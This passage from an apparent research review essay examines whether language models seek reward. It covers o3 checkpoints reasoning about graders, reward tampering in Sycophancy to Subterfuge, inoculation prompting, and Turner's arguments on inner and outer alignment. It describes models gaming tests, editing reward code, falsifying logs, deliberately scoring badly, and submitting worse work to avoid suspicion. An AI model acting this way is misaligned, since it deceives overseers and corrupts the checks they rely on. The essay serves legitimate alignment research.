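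The researchers think that the late checkpoint more often suspected a test, and that this distorted its choices. Results from GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model, give some support for this. When the preferences were placed in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader over users by 40 points and over the leadership by 19. After the researchers added one line hinting at a hidden purpose, the gaps became −5 and −9. In one transcript, it considered whether the grader's stated preference was a "trap". Such clear cases were rare among the o3 checkpoints, though. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps whatever its goals were.

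The case for trusting the documents over the prompts is partly circular, because it relies on the documents showing the growth in reward-seeking with training that the researchers expected, which the prompts do not show. A better reason is that the documents leave no stated conflict in the prompt for the model to recognise. But the prompt tests have some value, since they also identified the right authority when the researchers told a model whom to serve. A sceptic could take their results as a sign that the growth depends on how it is measured.

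Højmark and colleagues summarise related findings from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes on its models. Early in training, Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted its work accordingly. Even when the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it, a monitor that reads the network's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. A model can therefore be aware of a grader without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

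Claude Fable 5 provides stronger evidence because researchers intervened in its network. The network represented environments that were easy to exploit differently from those that were not, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the network's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was influencing what the model did. This does not show that the model cared only about reward, because a careful employee who forgot how the boss checks reports would also do worse on the checks, even if they cared about more than passing them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) accordingly treat Anthropic's results as evidence of grader awareness and not as direct measurements of reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their own experiment.

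### How much of this survives safety training?

All the results from the o3 checkpoints come from a model that the public never used, because OpenAI trained o3 further before release. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late checkpoint with the finished model on three tests.

| Test | Metagaming, before → after | Misbehaviour, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
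| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |
| Deliberately scoring badly | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The apparent success in the first row may mean only that the model learned to stop writing about its graders, and the researchers cannot yet tell. Both figures rose in the last row. Metagaming seems rare in ordinary use. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, automatic flagging followed by manual checks confirmed it in about 0.03 per cent of the assistant's turns.

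*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test, in which a hint about the reward conflicts with a direct instruction. The model followed the hint more often as reinforcement learning went on. The finished o3 followed it less often than the two checkpoints in that comparison, which a reader commenting on *A Toy Environment* tentatively attributed to safety training. Nobody has published results from the document experiment for the finished o3, so we don't know whether its honesty still depends on its grader.

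### Is reward hacking evidence of wanting reward?

Language models often cheat on coding tasks, and many people took this as proof that the models pursue reward, contrary to what Turner claimed in 2022. Turner replied in 2025 that "reward hacking" had come to mean both specification gaming, such as hard-coding the answers to unit tests, and reward optimisation, which is trying to raise the reward for its own sake, for example by rewriting the function that computes it. He thinks nearly all the behaviour researchers have observed is specification gaming.

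Højmark and colleagues agree with Turner that reward hacking doesn't imply reward-seeking. The boat that circled in a lagoon gamed its score without any notion of a score. A language model can do the same through a narrow habit. In Højmark and colleagues' example, a model always marks difficult tests to be skipped, without ever thinking about how anyone will grade it. Reward-seeking doesn't imply reward hacking either, because a reward-seeker with a good grader may never need to cheat.

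Turner also warns against taking a model's talk of reward literally. If a model writes "To get higher reward, I should do X", it may just mean "to do well". It may be repeating how AIs in its pretraining text talk about reward. It may want reward as a means to something else, or it may value reward itself. In 2022, he argued against only the last of these possibilities.

The best-known early test of tampering is Denison and colleagues' *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained an Anthropic model in a series of environments with deliberately flawed rewards. In early environments it could earn reward by flattering people, and in later ones by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then placed it in a new environment where it could edit the code that computed its own reward. Although nobody had trained it to edit that code, it did so in a small share of trials, well under 1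 per cent.

Denison and colleagues found it worrying that this happened at all. Turner found it reassuring that a model with a history of cheating and a broken reward function within reach almost always left the function alone. Both reactions are reasonable, since the experiment shows that tampering can emerge from milder cheating but seldom did in that model. The experiment can't show what a correct reward would have produced, because the training rewarded dishonesty from the start. The model is also several generations old now.

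More recent cases are harder to sort into Turner's two categories, which leave out much of the behaviour between hard-coding an answer and taking control of the score. Højmark and colleagues describe two such cases. In one, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what was in a task's hidden tests. In the other, from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model got hold of the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Neither model rewrote a reward function, but each took account of how someone would judge its work, so neither was following a blind habit like the boat's.

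### How close do the 2026 results come to Turner's test?

The document experiment is meant to detect models that act for reward without tampering with the reward process. Turner said in 2025 that nobody knew how to do this reliably. The experiment rules out that talk of graders is only loose language with no effect on behaviour, because it changes a belief and observes what happens, but it can't distinguish between the other readings.

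His prediction sets a higher standard: the model must prefer reward over the task in more than 70 per cent of clear choices across varied tasks. The 87 per cent figure does not meet this standard, because the grader in that condition favoured finishing the task, so the model did not have to choose between the two. The condition in which the grader favoured honesty comes closer. There, the late checkpoint avoided breaking its promise 91 per cent of the time, which generally meant giving up the task for the grader's approval. But an honest model would have done the same, and the result covers only one kind of task.

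Højmark and colleagues found that, without any invented documents, the early and late checkpoints acted for the grader in roughly 40 per cent of transcripts on several tests built to bring out reward-seeking. In one test, the user asked for an odd number while a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even ones. In a transcript the researchers selected, the late checkpoint answered 4, clearly choosing the reward over the task. However, the 40 per cent figure is well short of 70, and it depends on another language model's judgement of why the checkpoints took each action.

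The o3 run seems to meet Turner's requirement that the behaviour come from standard reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues' model does not, because they deliberately trained it to please graders.

Turner's remaining condition is that the model tries to influence the reward signal. Writing double quotation marks because a grader rewards them does not count, nor does reading a grading script. Redwood's models are a borderline case. They edited the test files that decided their reward, which is reward tampering if those files are part of the grader and specification gaming if they are part of the task. Turner's distinction is hard to apply when the grader is a file in the model's workspace. In any case, Redwood's training had rewarded the editing directly, and nobody gave those models a series of clear choices between the reward and the task.

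Turner's prediction still holds, but it is now less reassuring. His broader 2022 definition of a reward optimizer requires only that a model reliably prefer reward to the task. By that definition, the late o3 checkpoint had moved some way towards being a reward optimizer, without ever tampering with its reward.

His second prediction was that if such a model did appear, stories about reward-hungry AIs would be the cause. The o3 results offer limited evidence on this. The early and late checkpoints had the same pretraining, so pretraining cannot by itself explain why the grader's influence grew between them. Reinforcement learning could still have strengthened a character learned from those stories. Separating the effects of the stories and reinforcement learning would require running the document experiment on a model pretrained without text about AI, which nobody has yet done.

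## Can correct rewards strengthen behaviour they never reward?

The CoinRun agents learned the wrong goal because the coin never moved in training, and the failure appeared only after someone moved it. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) looked for a failure that doesn't require changing the tasks. They removed every cheating answer from a set of training examples, but the model they trained on the rest cheated more often on new problems of the same kind.

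### Training on honest answers only

The problems were short programming exercises. Each prompt included a few tests, one of which was wrong. One exercise asked for the smallest of three numbers, and the wrong test required the answer 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A correct program fails that test. To pass it, a program has to treat those exact inputs as a special case and return the wrong number, and the researchers counted any program that did so as an exploit.

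The experiment had three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote ten answers to each problem. Its instructions told it to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing the wrong ones, or it would not be rewarded. Under these instructions it exploited the tests 28 per cent of the time.
2. A language model acting as judge marked the exploits. The researchers discarded them and kept one honest answer for each problem, 146 in all.
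3. They finetuned GPT-4o-mini on these answers with the encouraging instructions deleted, so the model learned to give them in reply to the bare problem.

The researchers call this re-contextualization, which means training a model on an answer under a different prompt from the one that produced it. On new problems from the same collection, the trained model exploited the tests significantly more often than before. As a control, they trained a model on honest answers with the encouraging instructions left in place, and it exploited the tests less often than before. The honest answers alone therefore cannot explain the increase.

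### What the honest answers contained

The judge assessed only the final program, but training raised the probability of the whole reply, including the reasoning written before the program. Azarbal and colleagues had a language model classify that reasoning. It labelled half of the replies as mentioning a test, 32 per cent as stating an intention to pass the tests, and 20 per cent as noticing that one of the tests was wrong. In one kept answer, the model noticed that a test gave 10 as the largest of three numbers although one of them was 30. It planned to return the first number in certain cases to satisfy the tests, but then wrote a program that returns the true maximum.

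Let x be the problem alone and x⁺ the same problem with the encouraging instructions. An ordinary policy gradient samples a reply y from π(y | x) and adjusts log π(y | x) according to the reward. Here the replies came from π(y | x⁺), and training raised log π(y | x) for the honest ones. Training therefore strongly reinforces any way of thinking that is common under x⁺ and rare under x, whether or not it contributed to the honest program.

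Training on honest answers that often mention tests can increase exploits even though it also discourages them. Suppose a model intends to pass the tests in 10 per cent of its replies to the bare problem, and exploits them in half of those replies, for an overall rate of 5 per cent. Training might raise the intention to 40 per cent of replies and lower the share of those that exploit the tests to 30 per cent, which would bring the overall rate to 12 per cent. But if the model had started with the intention in 80 per cent of its replies, it would have exploited the tests 40 per cent of the time, and the same training would lower that rate to 30 per cent or less.

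Results from other models are consistent with this. The researchers trained several OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. GPT-4o then exploited the tests more often than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started at high rates, did so less often. Every model still exploited the tests more often than it did after training with the instructions left in.

These results also make "subliminal learning" a less likely explanation. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text written by a copy of itself, even if nothing visible in the text expresses the trait. This effect should largely disappear when a different model learns from the text. It may still have contributed to the increase in GPT-4o-mini, which was the largest.

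Turner, who suggested the experiment, considers it a success for his 2022 view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A reader of the post objected that this conflates two claims. The weaker claim is that training on written reasoning makes that reasoning more common, which is unsurprising because the reasoning is part of the model's output. The stronger claim is that training strengthens the computations inside the network that produced the output. An update makes the same words more likely through whatever parameter change is easiest, and that change may not involve the original computation. The experiment mainly supports the weaker claim. Training on the programs alone, with the reasoning deleted, would help separate the two claims, and the researchers agreed that this would be worth doing.

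### How much the experiment establishes

The set had only 146 examples, so the researchers could check many of the answers by hand. They found and removed two or three exploits that the judge had missed, but they may have missed a few more. The researchers had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, in which the model reasoned about a problem and then picked either an honest program or a special-cased one. That version needed no judge, so missed exploits cannot explain its result.

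Discarding exploits could also change the mix of problems. If the remaining problems were mostly ones where special-casing is awkward, the model might learn to associate talk of exploiting with such problems. Writing ten answers to each problem reduces this risk, because a problem that usually led to an exploit could also yield an honest answer.

One comparison in the post overstates the effect. Re-contextualized training on honest answers produced nearly as many exploits as ordinary training on exploits alone. But each exploit in the ordinary training came with instructions asking for it, and a model trained that way may learn to exploit tests only when told to.

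The main limitation is that the model was not trained under the same prompt it answered, as it would be in ordinary reinforcement learning. In the example above, replies that intend to pass the tests would earn the reward half the time and all others would earn it every time, so a policy gradient with correct rewards would make that intention rarer. Azarbal and colleagues say that re-contextualization is almost certainly not why today's leading models exploit tests. They worry more broadly that if some other part of training makes a model think more about exploits, it may exploit more, however well the grader catches them. A similar question applies to the o3 run, in which reasoning about graders increased while visible cheating stayed rare.

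### Screening exploits out of reinforcement learning

*Steering RL Training*, a comparison of ways to prevent reward hacking, comes closer to ordinary practice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, on programming problems that a function called run_tests was supposed to check. The model could replace this function by defining its own run_tests. Before training, it tried this in 0.09 per cent of replies. After 200 training steps without a safeguard, it tried in about 93 per cent of replies, including some where its program was correct anyway, and exploited the loophole in about 79 per cent.

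The researchers then added a monitor that ran the full set of real tests and so identified every exploit correctly. In one version, the monitor deducted as many points for an exploit as a correct answer earns, and exploits stayed near zero. In another, called screening, the algorithm deleted the exploits, so none of them affected the updates. The exploit rate still crept up to 0.9 per cent, and attempts to replace the function also became more common.

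The post attributes the increase to behaviour that accompanies exploits and remains after screening. A small example shows one way this can happen. Suppose the model writes 16 programs for a problem, and 8 of them replace the test function. Two of those 8 are correct, and so are two of the other 8. Screening deletes the 6 wrong programs that replaced the function, because they are exploits. That leaves 10 programs, of which 4 are correct, so the average score is 0.4.

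| | All 16 scored, exploits at 0 | Exploits deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Total push on programs that replace the function | 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0 | 2 × 0.6 = +1.2 |
| Total push on the other programs | 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0 | 2 × 0.6 − 6 × 0.4 = −1.2 |

Deleting the exploits removes all the cases where replacing the function failed, so replacing it becomes associated with success. The update then makes the model more likely to replace the function, even though every score in the right-hand column is correct. If the exploits stay in with a score of 0, the update doesn't make replacing it more likely. The experiment with filtered answers also discarded its exploits instead of penalising them.

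The practical effect was small, because screening kept the rate at 0.9 per cent instead of 79 per cent. Each version had only three training runs. The result is evidence for giving correct scores to all the replies rather than only some of them.

The same comparison included a less accurate monitor called a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity. The probe was right only 80 per cent of the time during training with penalties, but the trained models never exploited the loophole. When the researchers corrupted the perfect monitor's verdicts until 90 per cent were right, the exploit rate averaged 15 per cent, and one of the three runs learned to exploit heavily. They suggest that the probe may detect something that precedes an exploit, but they have not confirmed this. If they are right, a grader that responds to the causes of bad behaviour can prevent more of it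 than a more accurate grader that checks only results.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A grader that checks only the final answer also rewards lucky mistakes. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) gives the probability of this on a multiple-choice question as

P(right option | wrong reasoning) × P(wrong reasoning)

Suppose a model reasons wrongly on 60 per cent of questions with four options, and then in effect guesses. It picks the right option by luck in 15 per cent of all replies. If correct reasoning on the other 40 per cent always leads to the right option, then 15 of every 55 rewards, or 27 per cent, go to wrong reasoning. With ten options, the share falls to 13 per cent. The paper therefore closely examines the number and quality of the wrong options.

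Rewarding lucky answers does not necessarily teach a model to reason badly. In this example, wrong reasoning receives an average reward of 0.25 and correct reasoning receives 1, so over many samples the updates favour correct reasoning. The risk is greater when bad reasoning reliably produces correct answers. The models that learned to always answer A had found such a method, and training with correct labels did not discourage it.

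Developers could grade the reasoning as well as the answer, and Azarbal and colleagues suggest that training may need to reinforce the right reasons. But penalizing suspicious thoughts might only teach a model to stop writing them down. That could also be why the finished o3 wrote less about its graders on one test.

### The same answers under different instructions

If models can learn a bad habit from honest answers when the prompt is changed, changing the prompt might also stop them from learning one from bad answers. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting*. They finetuned models on examples of unwanted behaviour, adding an instruction to each training prompt that asked for that behaviour. They then tested the models without the instruction.

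In the programming experiment, every training answer hard-coded the result of a visible test. The inoculating instruction asked for code that works only on the given test. Models trained with it solved more new problems and exploited tests less than models trained on the same answers without it. With two of the four instructions the researchers tried, the trained model also did better than the original model, probably because it had still learned to write valid code and follow the format. Unrelated instructions, such as one forbidding a particular programming language, worked much less well, so changing the prompt between training and testing was not enough alone.

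| Answers used in training | Prompt during training | Effect on exploits under an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, written under encouragement to exploit | Encouragement removed | More than before training, for GPT-4o-mini |
| Honest, written under encouragement to exploit | Encouragement kept | Fewer than before training |
| Exploits | Ordinary | The model learns to exploit |
| Exploits | Asks for exploits | The model learns to exploit much less |

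Two other experiments by Wichers and colleagues bear more directly on correct rewards, because their labels were accurate. In one, a model learned to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. The researchers chose the training reviews so that those mentioning ambience always deserved a 3 or 4 and all others deserved a lower score. As with the coin at the end of the level, a model could score perfectly by checking for ambience. When the training prompts told the model to rate reviews mentioning ambience higher, it relied on ambience much less once the instruction was removed. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy that the model otherwise lost on reviews where the pattern was reversed.

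In the other experiment, a user proposed answers to arithmetic problems and was always right, so a model that agreed was right too. Ordinary training taught the model to agree even with wrong answers. Telling it during training that the user was correct reduced this habit. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

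One explanation is that the instruction leaves the model less to learn. In the two-action policy-gradient example, the push on the chosen action's logit was 1 minus that action's probability. If a model would exploit a test 5 per cent of the time under an ordinary prompt, an example of an exploit gives a push of 0.95. If an instruction raises that probability to 80 per cent, the push is only 0.2, and part of what the model learns may apply only when the instruction is present. This fits the finding that instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually gave better protection, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the settings measured. But the explanation is incomplete, because the original Qwen 2 model did not exploit tests under any of the four instructions, and they still protected it.

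### How exploiting tests can spread to other behaviour

A bad habit learned in training matters more if it leads the model to acquire others. Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can lead to more serious misbehaviour in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Learning to exploit tests can have a similar effect. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a model finetuned to exploit its instructions on tasks where this did little harm. Its rate of successful exploits on tasks where they would do serious harm rose from 28 to 78 per cent. Training only on tasks without oversight also raised the rate of exploits that required evading oversight, from 23 to 50 per cent. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which probably helped the behaviour spread.

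*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports the same kind of spread in reinforcement learning. Misalignment rose at about the time a model began to exploit its reward, and did not rise in runs where the model never found the exploit. When the training prompts presented exploits as acceptable, models still learned to use them but scored about as well on the alignment tests as models that never learned to exploit their reward. The rewards in these runs were wrong, but the comparison between prompts matters more for the question of what reward determines, because the same kind of rewarded behaviour led to different character traits depending on what the prompt implied about it.

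The researchers also tried to get this protection by training a model on synthetic documents saying that exploiting rewards is compatible with being aligned. The model asserted this belief even under hostile questioning and in debate, but the belief did not protect it from emergent misalignment. So the instruction doesn't work only by giving the model a belief that it will state.

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting on a larger scale, in its production reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in November 2025 that it substantially reduced emergent misalignment there, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). *Steering RL Training* adds that penalising exploits with an accurate monitor also limited the spread of misalignment in Anthropic's experiments. In its own runs with the small Qwen model, inoculation gave only modest protection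 against exploiting the loophole, and results varied widely between runs. These findings concern different outcomes, so inoculation may stop exploitation from spreading to the rest of a model's behaviour even if it does little to stop the model from exploiting its training environment.

### What inoculation leaves behind

An inoculated model has usually learned the bad behaviour, even if it seldom shows it. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The models behaved well without instructions, but telling them they were evil easily brought the misalignment back. So did telling them they write insecure code, or even secure code.

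Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless prompts can have this effect too. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the same instruction, and it then gave misaligned answers when told only to be honest and direct. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched facts about Hitler's life. Without inoculation, the model gave his name as its own in 31 per cent of replies in the test format. They inoculated ten copies with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, and seven gave Hitler's name in at most 1 per cent of replies. When the researchers restored that instruction, the rate approached 100 per cent. Instructions never to adopt an unexpected character also raised it substantially.

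These models trained on prepared answers, whereas in reinforcement learning a model trains on its own. To approximate that, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write false answers to trivia questions under an inoculating instruction, then trained it on those answers. Similar but harmless instructions no longer triggered misalignment. The exact training instruction still produced misaligned answers about 12 per cent of the time, compared with about 22 per cent after training on another model's answers. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 considerably, but not Qwen3-32B. A separate experiment used another model's answers and added that model's written reasoning to the training examples, which also reduced the problem but did not remove it.

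Later work in 2026 found similar limits. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) taught a model an invented word for situations where bad behaviour is appropriate. On one set of tests, the model's misalignment score was 0.21 by default and 0.51 when the prompt mentioned a quarantine. Negating the cue often failed to cancel its effect. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the internal states that different prompts produced in Qwen2.5 models. A prompt was more likely to bring back the unwanted behaviour if it produced an internal state resembling the one from training. This resemblance predicted the outcome better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The finding is a correlation in two behaviours, so it does not show that the resemblance causes the behaviour to return.

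A suitable instruction can also be hard to find. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculating prompts often failed to draw out the behaviour they were meant to guard against, perhaps because the original model refused harmful requests.

### When the rewards are random

A model trained with correct rewards can improve for reasons that have little to do with what was rewarded. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 after training with correct rewards.

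In a plain policy gradient, random rewards should have no effect on average. If the reward R is independent of the reply and b is the average reward, the expected update is

E[(R − b) · ∇θ log π] = (E[R] − b) · E[∇θ log π] = 0

Individual updates still move the model, but in no consistent direction. One explanation for the improvement is that practical algorithms modify the plain policy gradient. Under a PPO clipping limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, but a token at 0.9 never reaches its limit of 1.08, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Clipping might therefore make random updates favour whatever the model already tends to do. This model already tended to reason in the style of computer code, which happened to work well on mathematics.

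Critics dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that the clipping bias is too small to carry a signal, and that random rewards also help some models outside the Qwen family. Another explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test problems before. Given 60 per cent of the text of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains also largely vanished on problems from a 2025 competition.

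*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found another problem with the baseline. Qwen scored much lower when each question was put in the model's official chat format, and much of the apparent gain from training only brought it back to its score without that format. Random rewards did little for the Llama model and eventually harmed it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also reports that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

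Memorised problems cannot easily explain the results of a more recent experiment. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo 2, an open model, on prompts that contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens in place of the problem. Each reward was decided by a coin toss. Accuracy on real problems that the model had not trained on rose from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 per cent after 500 steps. The results were very different without the mathematics instruction. According to the paper, the instruction prompted the model to use abilities it already had, and some of the random updates happened to make those abilities more usable.

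These experiments do not show that the content of a reward is irrelevant. *Checking the Checkers* describes one comparison, on problems the models could not have memorised, in which only correct rewards produced stable gains. But a higher score after training with correct rewards does not by itself show that the model learned from the information in those rewards. To test this, researchers need to train the same model on the same prompts with uninformative rewards and compare the results.

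## Is it useful to divide the problem into outer and inner alignment?

The model that learned to exploit tests after training on honest answers is hard to classify. Its labels were correct, which seems to rule out an outer alignment failure. But nobody showed that it had an internal objective, so it doesn't strictly count as an inner alignment failure either. Some researchers think the division itself is at fault because it makes alignment look harder than it is. If they are right, developers don't need to create a perfect reward signal.

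### A plan in two steps

Paul Christiano, who made the low-stakes argument, doubts that anyone can look at a finished system and say which part is outer alignment and which is inner. He mostly uses the terms for a two-step plan, which he described in an AXRP interview that Turner quotes. The first step is to develop an objective that captures what people want, ideally exactly. The second is to build a system that has adopted that objective and isn't optimising for anything else.

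Dividing the problem into outer and inner alignment is attractive because developers control a reward function much more directly than they control what a network learns. They could first write a perfect reward, one that captures everything they want, and then work on getting the model to adopt it.

Christiano admitted that he was equivocating somewhat about the word "objective". The first step produces a way of scoring systems by their behaviour. In the second, developers hope that the system will adopt the same thing, or "some reflection" of it. Suppose a developer watches the office robot for a week and gives it 8 out of 10. The score is a judgement about the robot, and wanting to score 8 is a different goal from wanting rubbish in the bin.

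He also clarified that the reward does not have to equal the true value of every action. The two only need to agree closely enough in the states the agent can reach that the agent cannot predict where they differ. In *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment*, one contributor similarly asks only for a reward that would have good results if one particular AI maximised it as well as it could. This is much easier to achieve than a reward that is right in every possible situation, but a reward that meets this standard for one model may not meet it for a more capable one.

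### Turner's three objections

Turner argued against this division in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. CHAI, the research centre where he worked, publicised the essay in January 2023.

Turner first claims that developers do not need an objective that a very capable agent could safely optimise without limit. He calls the attempt to write one "robust grading", and thinks it may be harder than the whole alignment problem. Researchers have failed to find such an objective even for making diamonds, or for copying one strawberry and then doing nothing else. Since these goals are far simpler than human values, he suspects that the difficulty comes from robust grading itself.

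The second claim follows from his account of reward as something that shapes a network. A training signal doesn't have to resemble the goal it produces, just as a sculptor's chisel doesn't have to resemble the statue. Reward shaping relies on this, since it rewards intermediate steps that nobody values in themselves. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, illustrates the converse, that a model trained on a correct signal doesn't have to pursue that signal. It was trained only to predict text, and the text always supplied the right answer. Yet, as Quintin Pope points out in the essay, a user can easily get GPT-3 to pick out examples that it will predict badly.

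Turner thinks developers should concentrate on the accuracy of rewards in early and middle training, because late in training a superintelligent model could stop the grader's scores from influencing it. If it didn't want to change, it could secretly set its learning rate to zero, and if it wanted to change, it could set its own scores. His argument is reassuring only if the model has acquired good values by then.

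His third claim is that a model need not adopt the objective exactly, and that trying to make it do so goes against how minds form values. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not trying to activate his brain's reward system. Turner contrasts him with a woman who had an electrode implanted in her brain to treat chronic pain. She found the stimulation so pleasurable that she spent whole days on it and neglected her family. In his view, human values come from failures of inner alignment to the brain's reward system, the only process known to have produced them.

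He treats this as modest evidence, worth about one bit, which doubles the odds against the two-step plan. Someone who had given the plan a 1 in 2 chance of being a good approach would now give it 1 in 3. Even that update may be too large if the reward is perfect. The brain's reward system doesn't reliably reward what people ought to value, so it is good that people don't adopt it exactly, but this also means they aren't an example of what happens when the reward is right.

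Turner also expects models to learn many values, not all of which need to be good. A model that strongly cared about both people and paperclips could protect people and make paperclips. But he accepts that a weak value might not last. Someone who is afraid of spiders may decide the fear is silly and go to therapy to get rid of it, and a model might likewise get rid of a weak concern for people.

### Wanting diamonds and wanting a high score for diamonds

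The diamond example concerns an agent that has done exactly what the second step asks. Developers want diamonds, so they build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, and they train an agent to care about the grader's estimate. Turner objects that this agent doesn't care about diamonds. Suppose it is considering two plans:

| Plan | Diamonds produced | Grader's estimate |
|---|---|---|
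| Run a diamond factory | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Show the grader a fake film of a larger factory | 0 | 1,000,000 |

An agent that wants high estimates will make the film, while an agent that wants diamonds will run the factory. The second agent may also use estimates to compare plans, but only to get diamonds, and fooling its own estimator would make it worse at that.

A small error rate in the grader becomes more dangerous as the agent compares more plans. If one plan in a million fools the grader, an agent that compares ten plans has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one. An agent that compares ten million plans has a 99.995 per cent chance, and if the error is large enough, it will prefer that plan to all the honest ones. Turner is 95 per cent confident that real graders will have such weaknesses. He also thinks it wasteful to build an agent that tries to trick its grader and then work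 on making the grader hard to trick.

If the grader is perfect, its estimate for every plan the agent can think of equals the number of diamonds that plan would produce. The plan with the highest estimate is then also the plan that makes the most diamonds. Turner grants that the two goals coincide if making diamonds is the only way the agent can imagine to get the top estimate. He compares this to a superintelligent sociopath who wants only toasters, and who makes diamonds for as long as that is the only way to get toasters.

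The arrangement is hard to maintain with a physical grader, even one that punishes tampering. Suppose honest work earns 1 point a day for 10,000 days, and the grader deducts 100,000 points on the day it is tampered with. An agent that spends the first day rewriting the grader to award 1,000 points a day will still average about 990 points a day. A cap on the score would remove this incentive only if the agent could not remove the cap. So the diamond example is a good argument against relying on an almost perfect grader, but it has no practical force against a perfect one that the agent cannot alter.

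Rohin Shah, lead author on the *Goal Misgeneralization* paper, thinks it is unfair to compare an agent that has successfully learned to want diamonds with an agent that has a faulty grader, because teaching a model to want diamonds can also go wrong. Developers might accidentally reward a plan that produced only pictures of diamonds, which a perfect reward would prevent. But even with a perfect reward, they might reward a plan that produced real diamonds when the thought behind it was "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", and later find the model filling the universe with quartz.

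Turner replied that values can tolerate flaws better than a grader can. If one of the many influences that make a model seek diamonds were missing or weak, the others would still lead it to make them. Shah is worried about an influence that is present but wrong. A model that wants transparent rocks will use all its planning ability to get them, much as the other agent uses its planning ability to fool the grader.

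### Would a shaped model game its specification?

Turner proposed training an AI to make diamonds by rewarding it when it approached real ones. In a discussion of this proposal, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, pressed the related question of why, on Turner's account of shaping, the AI would not learn to exploit the labellers' mistakes.

Wentworth pointed out that the model would not need to understand the whole labelling process. If the labellers' errors followed any simple pattern, training could strengthen a tendency that fitted the pattern. He also argued that the old argument about optimisation carries over to Turner's terms. If developers reward X, and X is easy to describe using concepts the model already has, tendencies to pursue X should soon appear, and training should strengthen those that match X best until they dominate. If X is only a stand-in for what the developers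 want, the model ends up pursuing the stand-in.

Turner accepted that developers might need to be skilful and careful about the rewards they give. He claimed only that they would not need a grader that never overrates anything an AI could imagine. He also hoped that many values would jointly influence the model, so that a few bad ones would do limited harm. Wentworth doubted this, citing Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that removing only boredom from human values would lead to a terrible future.

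With a perfect reward, Wentworth's argument becomes a reason for optimism. If training favours whatever matches the reward most closely, and the labels contain no errors to learn, the best match is what the developers want. But several tendencies can match the reward equally well, as they did in CoinRun.

### What the division is still good for

The division identifies two different ways to fail. Shah, who is otherwise critical of sorting failures this way, thinks the boat race is clearly an outer failure and CoinRun an inner one. The two failures also need different remedies, since a better score would fix the boat race but the CoinRun agents needed to train on different levels.

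A correct objective also removes the pressure a faulty grader puts on a model to give bad answers. Turner agrees that rewarding good behaviour and penalising bad behaviour is better, other things being equal. He would justify this by its effect on the network, not by saying that the reward represents what people want. Either justification would lead a developer to choose an accurate test suite over a sloppy one.

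He also concedes that developers can train a chess program by rewarding only wins, because the whole board is visible and a program can tell who has won. They gain nothing by asking what a network would learn from a reward for capturing a queen. Shah compares the idea that training optimises a network for reward to Newtonian mechanics, and compares the detailed account of how updates change the network to quantum mechanics. The first idea is less accurate but easier to use, as long as people remember where it fails.

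Researchers who view reward as shaping a network still have to predict which goals a given reward will produce. Turner calls this the central problem and doubts that they will have a precise theory in time. One reviewer of his essay thought it was obviously correct that training shapes networks without directly setting their goals, but concluded that this makes alignment harder because developers have even less control than they thought. Another reader wanted a plausible account of how training could end well, and expected it to depend heavily on inspecting the network to see which values were forming.

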